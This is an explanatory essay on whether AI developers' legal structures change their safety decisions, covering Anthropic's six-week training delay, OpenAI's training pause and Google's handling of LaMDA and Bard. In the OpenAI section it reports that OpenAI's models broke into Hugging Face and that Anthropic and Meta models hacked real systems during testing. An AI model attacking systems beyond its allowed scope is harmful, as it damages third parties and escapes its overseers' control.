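Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57 to close at $106.45 after it delayed training its latest AI model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Each co-founder's roughly 240 million shares gained about $3.5 billion in a day.

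The rise does not prove that investors like caution, because some buyers may have been reacting to rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way of defeating encryption. They may have concluded that its unreleased models were extremely capable. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Whatever caused the rise, the decision made shareholders richer, so it is a poor test of whether Anthropic would put its mission ahead of them.

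There is also disagreement about how much the delay improved safety. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, instead estimates how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Its median estimate is two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so most of the work that leads to more capable models does not stop.

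Both could be right, because six weeks could erase much of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and still leave the world with almost the same time to prepare. Lifland rates another promise in the same announcement more highly: to wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop more capable ones. He estimates that keeping this promise throughout a period of very rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. His estimate comes from a forecasting model and has wide uncertainty, but it suggests that the six-week measure was less useful, even though it was more newsworthy.

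There is no public evidence that the trust or the board asked for the delay. Anthropic was, however, under pressure from critics. Several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with it. Shortly before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and on the day of the listing more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Amodei may have wanted to answer these critics, or he may have thought the delay was right.

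In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has little choice.

### OpenAI's pause and Google's chatbot

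OpenAI slowed down four months before Anthropic's announcement, but only after its models had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the main measure, a pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold while it tried smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In late August it was still delaying its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but it had released the model by November.

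Altman said safety was "more important than any company's momentum", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. No public evidence shows that the Foundation's safety committee ordered the pause. OpenAI is not publicly traded, so it had no share price from which to judge investors' reaction.

The pause is weak evidence about the effect of having a charity in charge, because almost any company whose software had just attacked another business would stop to find out why. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, so this kind of accident happened under a trust, a charity and an ordinary company structure. Anthropic temporarily changed its own pace around the same time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step, but that the industry needed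 "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

Google does not appear to have announced a similar delay in 2026. Its closest equivalent was in 2021, when it presented a chatbot called LaMDA but kept it from the general public. In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, Google executives told staff that wrong answers could do more damage to Google's reputation than to a start-up's. Google still announced a competitor, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a factual error, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

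Google, an ordinary company, held its chatbot back, while OpenAI, a developer under a charity's control, released one without telling all its directors. Google had commercial reasons to wait, since a chatbot could draw people away from the searches that earn its advertising money. It gave up its caution within about three months of OpenAI's release.

### Why these cases cannot isolate the effect of legal form

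Researchers struggled to isolate the effect of ownership even with thousands of hospitals to compare, and there are hardly any cases among AI developers. Idris's *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure* found that only four of 96 American AI start-ups had a structure of this kind. Only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have mission guardians.

Founders also choose their company's form, and those who worry about AI are more likely both to create a trust and to refuse a military contract. Anthropic's trust and its refusal could therefore have the same cause, and the company might have refused without the trust. The best evidence would come after the founders leave, when the trustees might have to defend the mission against executives who care less about it.

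Comparing OpenAI before and after it changed form in 2025 cannot isolate the effect of form, even though most of its leaders stayed. In the following year its models also became far more capable, competition intensified, and the two attorneys general began meeting with it regularly, so nobody can tell which of these changes affected a decision in 2026.

Competition makes developers' behaviour more alike, whatever their leaders want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this competition as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

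Trustees who cared only about safety might still race. If slowing down alone would postpone the danger by only a few days, they could decide to stay ahead and use the company's influence instead. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he says that a leading company can raise its rivals' standards. Similar conduct is therefore weak evidence that two boards have similar goals, which limits what Lévesque can conclude from finding that all three developers follow the market.

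Employees describe the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they could support a pause, but only if their rivals stopped too.

The public also sees a biased selection of decisions. A company has much more reason to announce a delay that makes it look responsible than to reveal that its directors argued about safety and then released the model anyway. The main reason outsiders know that OpenAI's safety committee requested two delays is that its chair had to testify in Musk's lawsuit.

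Some scholars draw firmer conclusions. *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) argues that combining for-profit incentives with nonprofit oversight is incoherent. It predicted that Musk's trial would be a critical test of whether such hybrids can keep their commitments, but the jury never reached that question.

Better records would do more than another lawsuit to show how boards behave. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who check its safety practices with roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei wants the law to require this of every leading developer. If the evaluators could also publish who made each major decision and whether any director or trustee objected, researchers could at least begin to compare the boards.
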